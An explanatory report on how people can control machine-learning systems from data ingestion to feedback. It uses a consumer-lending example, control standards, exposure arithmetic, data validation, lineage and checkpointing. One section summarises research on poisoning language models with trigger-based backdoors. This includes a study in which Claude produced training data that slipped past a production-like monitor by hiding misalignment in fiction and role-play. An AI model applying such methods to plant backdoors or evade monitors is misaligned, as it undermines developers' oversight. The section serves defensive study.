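# Controllability of machine-learning systems across the lifecycle: what a human overseer can do from data ingestion to feedback loops, and the limits of each control

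## What controllability is and where the controls sit

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person, or another agent outside the system, intervene in how it works. For example, it lets an engineer put last month's model back into service, or a loan officer set aside a score that looks wrong to her.

Controllability matters for machine learning in particular because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. Training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a set of examples. Nobody can read those weights and list everything the model will output, and the world the examples came from keeps changing after the model enters service. At some point the organisation that runs the model will want to correct it, replace it or turn it off. Its ability to do so often depends on whether somebody set up the necessary records and switches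 months earlier.

One example is a lender that offers instalment loans at online checkouts. When a customer applies, a model estimates the probability that they will default, and the lender's software refuses the loan if the estimate is above a cut-off.

### The two conditions

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has the fullest set of definitions. It requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes.

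Either condition can fail while the other holds. A lender may see on its dashboard that loan refusals have doubled, but be unable to respond quickly because its engineers need a two-week software release to change anything. Another lender may be able to switch its model off immediately, but have no way to know when to do so because it doesn't count refusals.

ISO/IEC defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent. Because the controller must be external, an AI system never controls itself under this definition, and a controllable system consists of two systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control. One kind of controller is the overseer, the person an organisation assigns to watch a system and intervene in it. Another is a script that cuts off the model when errors pass a threshold. Risk managers use "control" more loosely, for any measure an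 organisation uses to restrict a source of risk, but TS 8200 excludes that sense. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft standard, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring.

A "state" is a stage of operation that someone can recognise from internal parameters or outward behaviour, such as "version 12 answers every request" or "model off, fixed rule decides". ISO/IEC recommends that designers pick states that mean something to the business and last long enough to test. Qualified staff should be able to observe each state and reach it through defined operations. A complete list of states is impossible for a deep-learning model, because nobody can determine its whole range of outputs in advance.

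### The vocabulary of control

A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. The lender's cut-off and the configuration flag that turns the model off are both control points. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a given purpose. For example, to halt a run of bad approvals, the lender needs the cut-off and the flag, but not the button that starts a training run.

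Transfer of control is a change of controller. When the day-shift analyst releases the cut-off and the on-call engineer takes it over, control passes between them even if neither touches the setting. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) applies the term more widely, to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It includes both interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, where the user starts working directly in the agent's environment. Under ISO/IEC's narrower wording, only takeover would count, because a user who pauses the agent is already using a control point.

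The cost of control includes the resources an intervention uses and its effects on the outside world. If the lender turns the model off and sends every application to staff, it pays for their hours and loses the shoppers who won't wait.

A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state the controller is uncertain about. The lender's system might be in a safe state when the model is off and decisions follow a cautious fixed rule. A model that retrained overnight and hasn't been evaluated yet is in an unsafe state, even if it turns out to be good.

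Safety is distinct from correct operation. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit system that wrongly predicts a repayment risk and blocks a loan. The system has failed, but the failure does not put it in an unsafe state. For the applicant, however, the refusal is plainly an unwanted consequence, so whether the system is judged safe depends on whose consequences the designers decided to count.

An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or can't execute instructions that would otherwise be feasible. The lender's system would be in this state if a flood of requests left its servers too busy to read the flag that turns the model off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists ways around the blocked control point: terminating the machines the system runs on, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials.

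ISO/IEC divides the transition from one state to another into up to two parts. In the launching part, the system calls functions and allocates resources; for instance, the lender's servers load the older model into memory. In the adaptation part, which not every transition has, the surroundings react and the system adjusts until it settles. If a transition fails, the system can return to its original state and may try again from there. The control as a whole is effective if it works as intended, through the correct span of control, with acceptable side effects. Some side effects are permanent, as ISO/IEC notes about manufacturing, and the same is true of money a lender has already paid out.

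### From data to feedback

Engineers call the work of building and running such models machine-learning operations, or MLOps. Sources divide this work differently. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma et al., 2023) groups it into data engineering, model engineering and operations, with supporting activities such as versioning. A finer division into six phases is better for studying controls, because what an overseer can act on changes from one phase to the next.

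Data engineering comes first. The lender gathers past applications and repayment records, cleans them, labels each loan as repaid or defaulted, and computes features, which are the model's inputs, such as the ratio of debt to income. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on production engineering tasks, specifies that this work should produce a validated version of the dataset, a report on its quality, and lineage, the record of which data, code and settings produced which dataset, model and output. The feature work should also produce a baseline of training inputs that engineers can later compare with live inputs.

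In training, software fits the model to the data. It often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state that let the run resume from that point. This phase produces evaluation results and a candidate for release.

Model management determines what happens to the candidate. A model registry stores every version with its lineage and approval status. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), which describes the machine-learning pipeline of an American particle-physics laboratory, calls for engineers to keep and version all the training datasets for each model as well. A lender that kept only the finished model could redeploy it but couldn't trace which bad records had shaped it.

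Deployment connects the approved version to an endpoint, the network address at which it receives requests and returns outputs. Engineers seldom send it all the traffic at once. In the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers described repeatedly retraining models and releasing each new one to growing fractions of the population. Releasing a model to a small first share of live traffic is called a canary release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes pipelines that act before that stage, automatically keeping a model out of service if it misses a safety threshold or lacks verifiable provenance.

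Monitoring compares the live system with a reference, mainly to detect drift, which is a change over time in the model's input data or in the relation it learned to predict. A recession would cause both kinds of drift for the lender, because different people would apply and the same income would no longer indicate the same ability to repay. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory readings stay normal, so the tools used to monitor ordinary software will miss the decline. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes the runbook, a prepared guide for staff to use when monitoring shows degradation. It lists who owns the problem, how to assess it, and which rollback or fallback to use. A rollback replaces the version in service with an earlier one, and a fallback, such as a fixed rule or a person, handles requests in the model's place.

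The last phase, feedback, leads back to the first. According to *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024), the learning algorithm typically uses the system's new output to produce new versions of the model. For the lender, today's approvals determine which repayment records exist next year, because applicants it refuses have no loan to repay.

Control in one phase can depend on what other phases provide. An overseer who wants to roll back the loan model needs telemetry from deployment to see the fault, a registered earlier version to return to, and lineage from data engineering to know whether that version shares the fault. Organisations often have these pieces separately. In their review of 44 studies, Nirujan and colleagues found many mechanisms that detect, document or govern one part of the lifecycle, but few that connect live signals, lineage and accountable people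 in a single working loop.

### The control operations

The table lists the actions an overseer can take in each phase. The last column shows who usually takes them, though this varies with the size of the organisation. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) found that MLOps engineers are mainly responsible for monitoring, while others, including the site reliability engineers who keep online services running, use the monitoring data to analyse problems. People outside engineering also hold some controls. For example, in the pulp mills Faubel and colleagues describe, machine operators accept or reject the model's recommendations.

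| Control operation | Phase | What it acts on | Who normally performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block data | Data engineering | Incoming records that fail a check | Automated check, set up by a data engineer |
| Quarantine data | Data engineering | Suspect records, which move to separate storage | Data engineer |
| Withdraw data | Data engineering | Records already in a dataset, and the models that used them | Data engineer with a privacy or legal officer |
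| Pause training | Training | The running training job | Machine-learning engineer |
| Rewind training | Training | Weights and training state, which return to a checkpoint | Machine-learning engineer |
| Repeat training | Training | A past run's data, code and settings, corrected where necessary | Data scientist |
| Refuse promotion | Model management | A candidate version in the registry | Model-risk reviewer or automated gate |
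| Roll back | Model management and deployment | The version in service | MLOps engineer or on-call engineer |
| Limit traffic | Deployment | The rate or share of requests that reaches the model | Site reliability engineer |
| Divert traffic | Deployment | The route of requests, which go to a fallback | Site reliability engineer |
| Disable the endpoint | Deployment | The address at which the model answers | MLOps engineer or site reliability engineer |
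| Disregard an output | Deployment | One output, which then plays no part in the decision | Loan officer or other user |
| Override an output | Deployment | One output, which the overseer's own decision replaces | Loan officer or other user |
| Reverse an output | Deployment | A decision that has already taken effect | Senior loan officer or complaints team |
| Stop the system | Deployment | The whole running system, including actions in progress | Operator or on-call engineer |
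| Retrain after degradation | Monitoring | The model, with newer data | Machine-learning engineer or automatic trigger |
| Break a feedback loop | Feedback | The effect of the model's outputs on its next training set | Data scientist with the product's owner |

The table leaves out alerts because an alert does not change the system. The loan model keeps producing outputs at the same rate until somebody reads the alert and uses one of the operations above.

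### Does control need explanation?

Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger, three researchers at Austrian universities, proposed "Controllable AI" in 2023. They argue that nobody should presume any AI system reliable, so every system needs controls that detect when it deviates too far from its target or typical behaviour, and methods for recalibrating it or shutting it down. They reject, as a starting point, the requirement common in writing on trustworthy AI that people be able to explain a model's outputs.

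They argue by analogy with people, who reach many decisions subconsciously and can't explain them. Institutions still manage human decision-makers by checking results and correcting errors, so requiring software to explain itself demands more of it than of a loan officer. The authors add that most people know little about how digestion works but still notice when it goes badly wrong. The techniques they suggest include sanity checks based on knowledge or on far simpler models, and non-AI alternatives that can take over a process. They insist that designers assume failure from the outset, because these methods can't be added to a finished product.

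Detection is the weak point, because to notice a deviation from correct behaviour, someone has to know roughly what correct behaviour is. A sanity check will catch a default probability of 140% but not one of 6% that should have been 20%, and the lender may wait months for the repayment record that exposes the mistake.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight. They argue that this ability depends on understanding the system, for which explainability and interpretability tools are often critical. Their position and the Austrian one conflict less if we ask separately for each operation whether the overseer needs that understanding. An engineer who sees approvals jump by a third can roll back the model without knowing the cause. A loan officer deciding whether to override one score has no aggregate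 change to rely on, so a reason for the score helps her. Faubel and colleagues report from industry that users bypass deployed models whose accuracy, and especially whose explainability, falls short of their expectations.

Manheim and Homewood's main contribution is to distinguish control from oversight. Control acts before or during operation, through technical or operational means, and aims to prevent failure. Oversight either happens after the fact or is part of management and governance, and it works through detection, remedy and incentives. In lending, a hard limit on loan size and a loan officer's approval of each large loan before it goes out are both control, while a monthly audit and an appeals process are oversight. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs control. For example, an anomaly detector that alerts a person can't prevent harm unless that person can switch something off.

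The boundary between control and oversight depends partly on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector at the end. It is an automated process under oversight if the line and the inspector are treated as separate, and a process with a human control inside it if they are treated as one system. They hold that managers should choose a description and document it, because the choice affects how people run the system. Most of the operations in the table are control in this sense, but reversing an output is remedial oversight because the decision has already taken effect. European law draws the line differently. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the AI Act places the stop button under human oversight and requires the provider to build it for the deployer's staff to use.

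A company that says "a human is in the loop" has not shown that the human can prevent anything. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve computed decisions in systems that were not designed to take their judgement into account. They also argue that meaningful supervision may be impossible for systems that run too fast or are too poorly understood to supervise in real time. In their view, the developer or deployer must show that the chosen methods are sufficient for the risk. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that power grids and other critical infrastructure should be given more autonomy only while people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

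### Exposure

Whether people can act in time is a question of arithmetic. Exposure is the number of harmful outputs that a system produces between the start of a fault and the moment a control takes effect:

exposure = request rate × share of harmful outputs × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect)

Suppose the lender's data supplier starts sending annual income in a field meant for monthly income. Applicants appear to earn twelve times their actual income, and some get loans they can't repay. The model answers 50 requests a second, and 0.2% of its outputs are harmful in this way. Staff take five hours to notice and 40 minutes to agree on a response. The switch-off takes five minutes to carry out and another 15 to reach every server. In those six hours (21,600 seconds), the system produces 50 × 0.002 × 21,600 = 2,160 harmful outputs.

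Suppose engineers build a better switch and cut the last 20 minutes to two. That would prevent 108 harmful outputs, or 5% of the total. Halving the time to detect would prevent 900. Without good monitoring, detection can take far longer than all the other steps combined. If the lender noticed the fault only through missed payments, and first payments fell due after 30 days, it would make 259,200 harmful loans before anyone had reason to look.

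The formula assumes the request rate and the harmful share stay constant during the fault. If they vary, exposure is the integral of their product over the same period. The formula also counts every harmful output equally, so a bad loan of €50 counts as much as one of €5,000. It still shows which term a control changes. A canary release that sends 5% of traffic to a faulty new version cuts exposure to a twentieth of what a full release would cause, if staff notice the fault just as quickly in the smaller sample.

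A low total helps little when each output does its damage immediately. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch, where harm occurs before the control or the human can react. If the lender pays the shop as soon as the model's score clears the cut-off, no overseer can intervene first. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that a system in this position should slow down, or hold its outputs in a buffer, until supervision catches up. A lender that pays shops at the end of the day gains several hours to cancel a bad loan before any money moves.

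For harm that has already happened, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the lender's auditors review 80% of the loans from those six hours, spot half of the harmful ones among them and correct 90% of those they spot, they repair 36% of the damage, leaving about 1,380 of the 2,160 harmful loans uncorrected.

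## Blocking, quarantining and withdrawing data

Keeping a bad record out of a training set is much easier than dealing with it later. If the lender notices the annual incomes entered in its monthly-income field before the next training run, it only has to correct or delete some files. After that run, it also has a model trained on those files, and deleting them won't change the model's weights.

The mistake can also outlast the fault that caused it. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens at Meta, where software retrains many models every few hours or days. If a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound, the features that depend on audio become wrong and the news feed's ranking suffers. When engineers repair the app, the ranking goes wrong again, because the model has by then retrained on the broken features. Fixing a bug like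 this often takes longer than the interval between two training runs.

Testing the new model before release may not catch the problem. The usual test uses a hold-out set, a small share of the data that the training job sets aside. The hold-out set comes from the same corrupted data, so a model that has learned the error will still score well on it, and somebody has to check the data separately.

### The validation gate

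A validation gate is software that checks each incoming batch of data against a description of good data and stops any batch that fails. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation derives this description, called a schema, from earlier datasets. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), the schema includes summary statistics for each feature, unlike a database schema, and a user approves it before the tool applies it.

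The lender's income error can pass checks of structure, range and completeness. The gate first checks that every expected column is there and holds the right type of value. The bad batch passes because 36,000 and 3,000 are both numbers. It also passes the range check if the lender set the upper limit at €100,000 a month to allow for a few very rich customers. The third check measures completeness, the share of values that aren't missing, and the batch passes because it has no missing values.

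Only the last check, which compares the batch's distribution with a reference, has a chance. A simple version that Shankar and colleagues describe uses a rolling week. If Q is some daily statistic, such as mean income, the gate accepts today's value when

|Q(today) − mean of Q over the last 7 days| ≤ z × standard deviation of Q over those days

where z sets how strict the gate is. Say the lender's daily mean has averaged €3,000 with a standard deviation of €60, and z is 3. The gate then accepts anything from €2,820 to €3,180. If the faulty supplier provides 5% of the records, multiplying their incomes by twelve raises the mean to €4,650, and the batch fails. If the supplier provides 0.5%, the mean rises only to €3,165, and the batch passes. The lender would do better to check each supplier's file before merging them, because in that one file the mean would be €36,000.

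How often a gate raises false alarms also depends on which past data it uses for comparison. If it compares each Monday only with the day before, it will raise an alarm every week, and comparing Black Friday with an average November day will also trigger one. Meta's engineers therefore stored a summary of each day's data and compared each new day with many individual past days. They also grouped features that tend to move together, so that one broken log didn't set off hundreds of separate alarms. On Instagram data, their method improved precision, the share of alarms that are real, by an average factor of 2.1 over the baseline.

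Experts can realistically write the rules by hand for only part of their data, typically the important columns, as the Microsoft researcher Yeye He notes in *Auto-Validate* (2021). Software can infer the rest from values it has already seen, but those rules must also hold for values it hasn't seen. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a method that generates checks from a pipeline's own past runs, sometimes with only seven days of history. On 2,000 production pipelines, the method did substantially better than a range of commercial tools.

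### Quarantine, release and switching off a source

When a batch fails, the gate moves it to storage that training jobs can't read, records which check it failed and notifies a data engineer. Training either waits or continues without the batch. The deployed model does not change.

A person then has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. If the lender has just opened in Switzerland, the higher incomes are real, so the engineer updates the schema and releases the batch. If the supplier confirms its mistake, she can divide the incomes by twelve and release the corrected file as a new version. If nobody can establish the true values, she rejects the batch. Rejection has a cost that is easy to overlook: if the file came from one chain of shops, that chain's customers disappear from the training data for the period. (Records that the model's own decisions influenced need a different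 kind of exclusion, because no value in them is wrong.)

If the bad files keep coming, the engineer can switch off the source, provided she has a separate switch for each supplier and a plan for the columns that will be empty. She also needs to know where else the data goes, because blocking it from the training set doesn't protect the live model, which reads the same income field each time a customer applies. To stop the bad approvals, the lender also has to cut the supplier off from live scoring and set up another way for the loan software to decide without an income figure.

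### How many batches a person must review

A stricter gate catches more corrupt batches and stops more good ones. If N batches arrive each day, p is the share that are truly corrupt, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

batches in quarantine per day = N × (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the lender receives 400 batches a day from shops, credit bureaus and other suppliers, and eight of them (2%) are corrupt. The table compares two settings of the gate.

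| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Corrupt batches quarantined per day | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Clean batches quarantined per day | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| Total for a person to review | 26.8 | 9.9 |
| Corrupt batches that pass | 0.8 | 2.0 |

At 15 minutes per batch, review takes 6.7 hours a day under the strict setting and about two and a half under the loose one. Under the strict setting, nearly three out of four quarantined batches are fine. A reviewer who learns this will probably start releasing batches without looking closely, and the real detection rate will then fall well below 90%.

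Meta encouraged engineers to set an alert for any feature whose completeness dropped by more than 30%, but there were so many false alarms that the engineers silenced the alerts. Some got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually gave up on the method. Too much blocking also makes the model in service go stale.

The calculation depends on what counts as corrupt. Shankar and colleagues call a batch corrupt only if a model retrained on it performs worse, for example with accuracy 5% below its seven-day average. This definition is sensible for a company with tens of thousands of features, some of which are nearly always broken without affecting predictions. But it excludes data that does harm without lowering average accuracy.

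### Tracing a bad source

Sometimes the lender will discover a bad source only after its data has spread. The overseer needs dataset versioning and lineage to find out where the data went. Under versioning, every change to a dataset creates a new version with its own identifier and leaves the old one unchanged.

*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* sets out what the lineage records should contain. A catalogue stores permanent facts about each dataset, including its identifier, its location, how it was made and its parent datasets. The catalogue also logs every change to facts that aren't permanent, such as the dataset's owner and how long to keep it. A second registry links every model experiment to its dataset, code and software environment. The laboratory also plans to mark periods of data as "good" when measurements and timestamps are within tolerance, and to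 restrict who can delete datasets.

With records like these, an engineer can trace bad data through the datasets derived from it. Suppose the lender learns on 9 March that a supplier's files have been wrong since 2 March. An engineer searches the catalogue for datasets made directly from those files and finds a week of raw application tables. She then searches for datasets made from those tables, and repeats the search on each result until it returns nothing new. She finds a cleaned table, a feature table, two versions of the loan model's training set and a dataset that the fraud team built for itself. Finally, she looks up which models used any of these datasets and finds two, including a fraud model she had never heard of.

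She then marks the affected datasets as withdrawn so that no new training run can use them, and builds corrected versions. The two models are still running, and their owners must decide whether to roll them back or retrain them. The search identifies which models used the bad data, but it doesn't show how many rows in each training set were wrong or how much they affected the model.

It is harder to decide whether to delete the withdrawn versions. If the overseer deletes them, nobody can repeat the training runs that used them or work out later what went wrong. She could keep them and restrict access, but the data would still exist, which is unacceptable if it was withdrawn because a customer had a legal right to have it erased.

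### What gets past the gate and the catalogue

The income error passed three of the four checks, and errors of this kind are common. Shankar and colleagues call schema validation necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines have some and still suffer many corruptions. Gradual errors are even harder to catch. If an error raises a supplier's figures by 1% a week, a rolling reference rises with them, and staff may mistake the error for an ordinary change in the customers.

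Deleting a source also leaves behind any data computed from it. The lender's feature table might include the average income in each applicant's postcode. Averages calculated during the bad week remain wrong after the supplier's files are deleted, and they affect applicants whose own records were always correct. An analyst may also have copied the table to a laptop, and the catalogue can't trace that copy unless someone registered it.

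Lineage records for outside data often start on the day of purchase or download. The lender knows which company sold it a file of incomes, but perhaps not where that company got them. Guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies (NSA, 2025) treats the data supply chain as one of three main areas of risk, alongside poisoned data and drift. A digital signature can reveal that somebody altered a file after the supplier signed it, but it can't reveal errors or poisoned data that were already in the file.

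Large language models have this problem on a much larger scale because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. They add that data for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

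### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting training examples to change what a model learns. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model looks normal in ordinary tests.

The success of a data-poisoning attack can depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. People used to measure such attacks by that share, which suggested that larger training sets were safer. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more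 than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, too small a share for any check on averages to detect. Reading a sample won't help much either. If documents average 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the largest training set contains about 260 million documents, and a team that reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding even one of the 250.

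The result is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model. The researchers also did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Screening every document with another AI model avoids the sampling problem, but the screen can be wrong. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude to produce training examples that would pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, but would leave a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play,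 which shows that harmful training data can look harmless to a monitor. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker may be unable to do. Screening is also only one of several defences at Anthropic.

A screen that judged each document correctly in isolation could still let a backdoor through. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports poisoned data that did almost nothing by itself but produced a backdoor when combined with clean data. In one experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing a German word, in reply to a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model answered Michael in German 72% of the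 time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the task (number lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German. It attributes the trait mostly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

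L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Clarke and colleagues picked these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the experiment is not independent evidence. The formula also does not explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data.

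Unrelated clean data had no such effect in the German experiment. The language experiments used two small models and mostly a light form of fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in large models or in training from scratch. But the finding undermines a natural way to use quarantine, in which an engineer trains a test model on a suspect batch and releases the batch if nothing looks wrong. That test may miss poison that becomes active only under other training conditions.

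### What defenders can do

Defenders have the advantage of moving second. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender, who can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. Defenders can likewise use the examples that Claude found in Anthropic's stress test to test and improve the next monitor.

One response to Clarke and colleagues' result is to judge the data mixture as a whole. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) proposes predicting, before training, whether a dataset will make a model misaligned. A language model reads sample rows and an auditor's report, then rates the data from 0 to 100 on four factors that earlier research linked to broad misalignment. A classifier then uses the forecast to flag rows, judging each by the effect that many similar rows would have on a model.

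An overseer can also test the model while it trains. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a test that asks each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and classes it as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers are misaligned. If all 72 are usable, five misaligned answers are enough. This test catches a model that is broadly misaligned. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the models in Clarke and colleagues' experiments behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

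Clarke and colleagues suggest removing possible triggers before mixing data sources. If each supplier's text has its own template or tag, a model can learn to link that mark to bad behaviour, so engineers could strip or standardise such marks first. Nobody has tested this yet. For the same reason, the lender should store each record's origin in its catalogue, where an engineer can trace it, rather than in the text that the model reads.

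## Pausing, rewinding and repeating training

Once bad data has reached a training run, the overseer has to intervene in the run as well as clean the files. If the run is over, the overseer has to train the model again.

The lender's default model might train in 40 minutes on one server. An engineer who spots a mistake during training can stop the job, fix it and start over. A large language model may train on thousands of chips for months, so its developers want to avoid starting over because of an error in week six. Most techniques for intervening in a live run therefore come from developers of large models.

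### Changing a run in progress

In each training step, the software shows the model a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Engineers watch the loss during the run. If it stops falling, they may lower the learning rate, change the mix of data or abandon the run.

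Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, point out that existing tools show engineers how a training run is going but offer no general way to intervene. Changing something usually takes code written for that one run. Their open-source system adds a common interface. The programmer of the training code first lists the settings others may change, such as the learning rate, and the actions they may request. Each setting has a data type and an optional permitted range. The actions are evaluating the model, saving or loading a checkpoint, pausing, and stopping. People, scripts and AI agents all send requests in the same format to one queue.

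A request waits in a queue until the training code reaches a point that the programmer has chosen, usually between two steps, when no weight update is half finished. This report calls these moments "safe points" because ISO/IEC uses Zhang and colleagues' term, "control points", for switches and flags. At each safe point, the software records the latest measurements, runs any automatic controllers that are due, and then checks and applies the waiting requests one at a time. A journal records who asked for what, when, and whether it worked. In one demonstration, an AI agent asked for a checkpoint at 6:01:46, and two seconds later the journal showed a saved checkpoint from step 200 and the model's loss at that step.

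An overseer who uses such a system has to read the journal, because the immediate reply to a request confirms only that the system received it. The system also changes out-of-range numbers to the nearest permitted value. Suppose an engineer wants a learning rate of 0.00002 but types 0.2 by mistake, and the upper limit is 0.001. The run continues at 0.001, which is 50 times too high but looks like an ordinary setting. Refusing the request would have exposed the error. If the training process hangs, it never reaches the next safe point, so someone has to kill it from outside and lose all the work since the last checkpoint.

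Programmers can hide dangerous actions from an AI agent while leaving them available to people. In five demonstrations, GPT-5.5 acted as the agent and steered training through several rounds, each with a fresh model. On Countdown, a number puzzle, accuracy at the hardest level rose from 3.2% in the round without the agent to 23.2% in the best later round. Zhang and colleagues don't present these scores as controlled comparisons, and picking the best of several rounds would raise the figure somewhat even if the agent's choices were random. On another task, one of the agent's data mixtures made the result worse. Training also has to pause while the agent chooses its next action. For high-stakes use, the researchers recommend approval gates, spending limits, rollback policies and task-specific safety checks.

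### Rewinding and skipping data

Pausing a run leaves the weights as they are. If they are already damaged, the engineer has to rewind by loading a checkpoint from before the trouble began. Besides the weights, the checkpoint needs the optimiser state (running averages that the software uses to size each adjustment), the state of the random number generator and the run's position in the data. Without that position, the resumed run may repeat some batches and miss others, and the engineer can't skip a chosen stretch of the data.

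Google's engineers repeatedly rewound training while building PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that the loss suddenly jumped about 20 times during the run, at irregular intervals. Each time, the engineers returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, including those around the jump. The loss did not jump again at the same point.

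To test whether the skipped batches contained bad data, the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint, and the loss stayed normal. They concluded that a jump requires a particular combination of data and weights. A validation gate would not have prevented these jumps, because the batches themselves were not faulty.

PaLM's software could repeat any stretch of training bit for bit. This made the experiment possible, but it also meant that rewinding alone would have reproduced the same jump, so the engineers had to change something as well. Meta's engineers made a different change when they trained a language model with 175 billion parameters. *OPT* (2022) reports that when the loss diverged, they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

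Sometimes the best decision is to abandon the run. The compute is lost, but the checkpoints remain, and somebody should mark them as rejected in the registry. Otherwise a colleague who needs a half-trained model for an experiment may use one of them.

### How often to save, and how long to keep

Saving takes time, and so does repeating work after a crash. In 1974 John Young published a rule for balancing the two. Let d be the time a save takes, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saving costs a share d/T of the run's time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. Therefore

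share of time lost ≈ d/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −d/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so the best interval is

T = √(2 × d × M)

Failures are common in large runs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every three hours. At that rate, if a save takes five minutes, Young's rule gives a best interval between saves of √(2 × 5 × 180) ≈ 42 minutes. The run loses about 12% of its time to saving and another 12% to repeating work lost in failures. Saving every ten minutes or every three hours would raise the total loss to 53%. The better way to reduce the loss is to save faster. At 30 seconds per save, the best interval falls to 13 minutes and the total loss to about 7.5%. Young's rule assumes that training stops during a save, that failures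 occur at random and that restarting takes no time, so real runs depart from it.

The rule is designed for crashes, which engineers notice at once and can recover from with only the latest checkpoint. A fault in the data or settings may go unnoticed for days, and it affects every checkpoint saved in the meantime. A run that saves every 42 minutes produces 34 checkpoints a day. If the software keeps only the latest 20 to save space, the oldest is 14 hours old. An engineer who finds on Friday that a supplier's file went wrong on Monday then has no clean checkpoint and must restart training from the beginning.

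Keeping every checkpoint is expensive. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, and a month of checkpoints would fill a petabyte. Developers commonly compromise by keeping fewer of the older checkpoints. If they keep every checkpoint from the last day and one a day from the previous month, they can go back a month with 64 terabytes of storage. An engineer who discovers on Friday a fault that occurred on Monday then loses the four days of training since the fault, plus up to one more day because the older checkpoints are a day apart.

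### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

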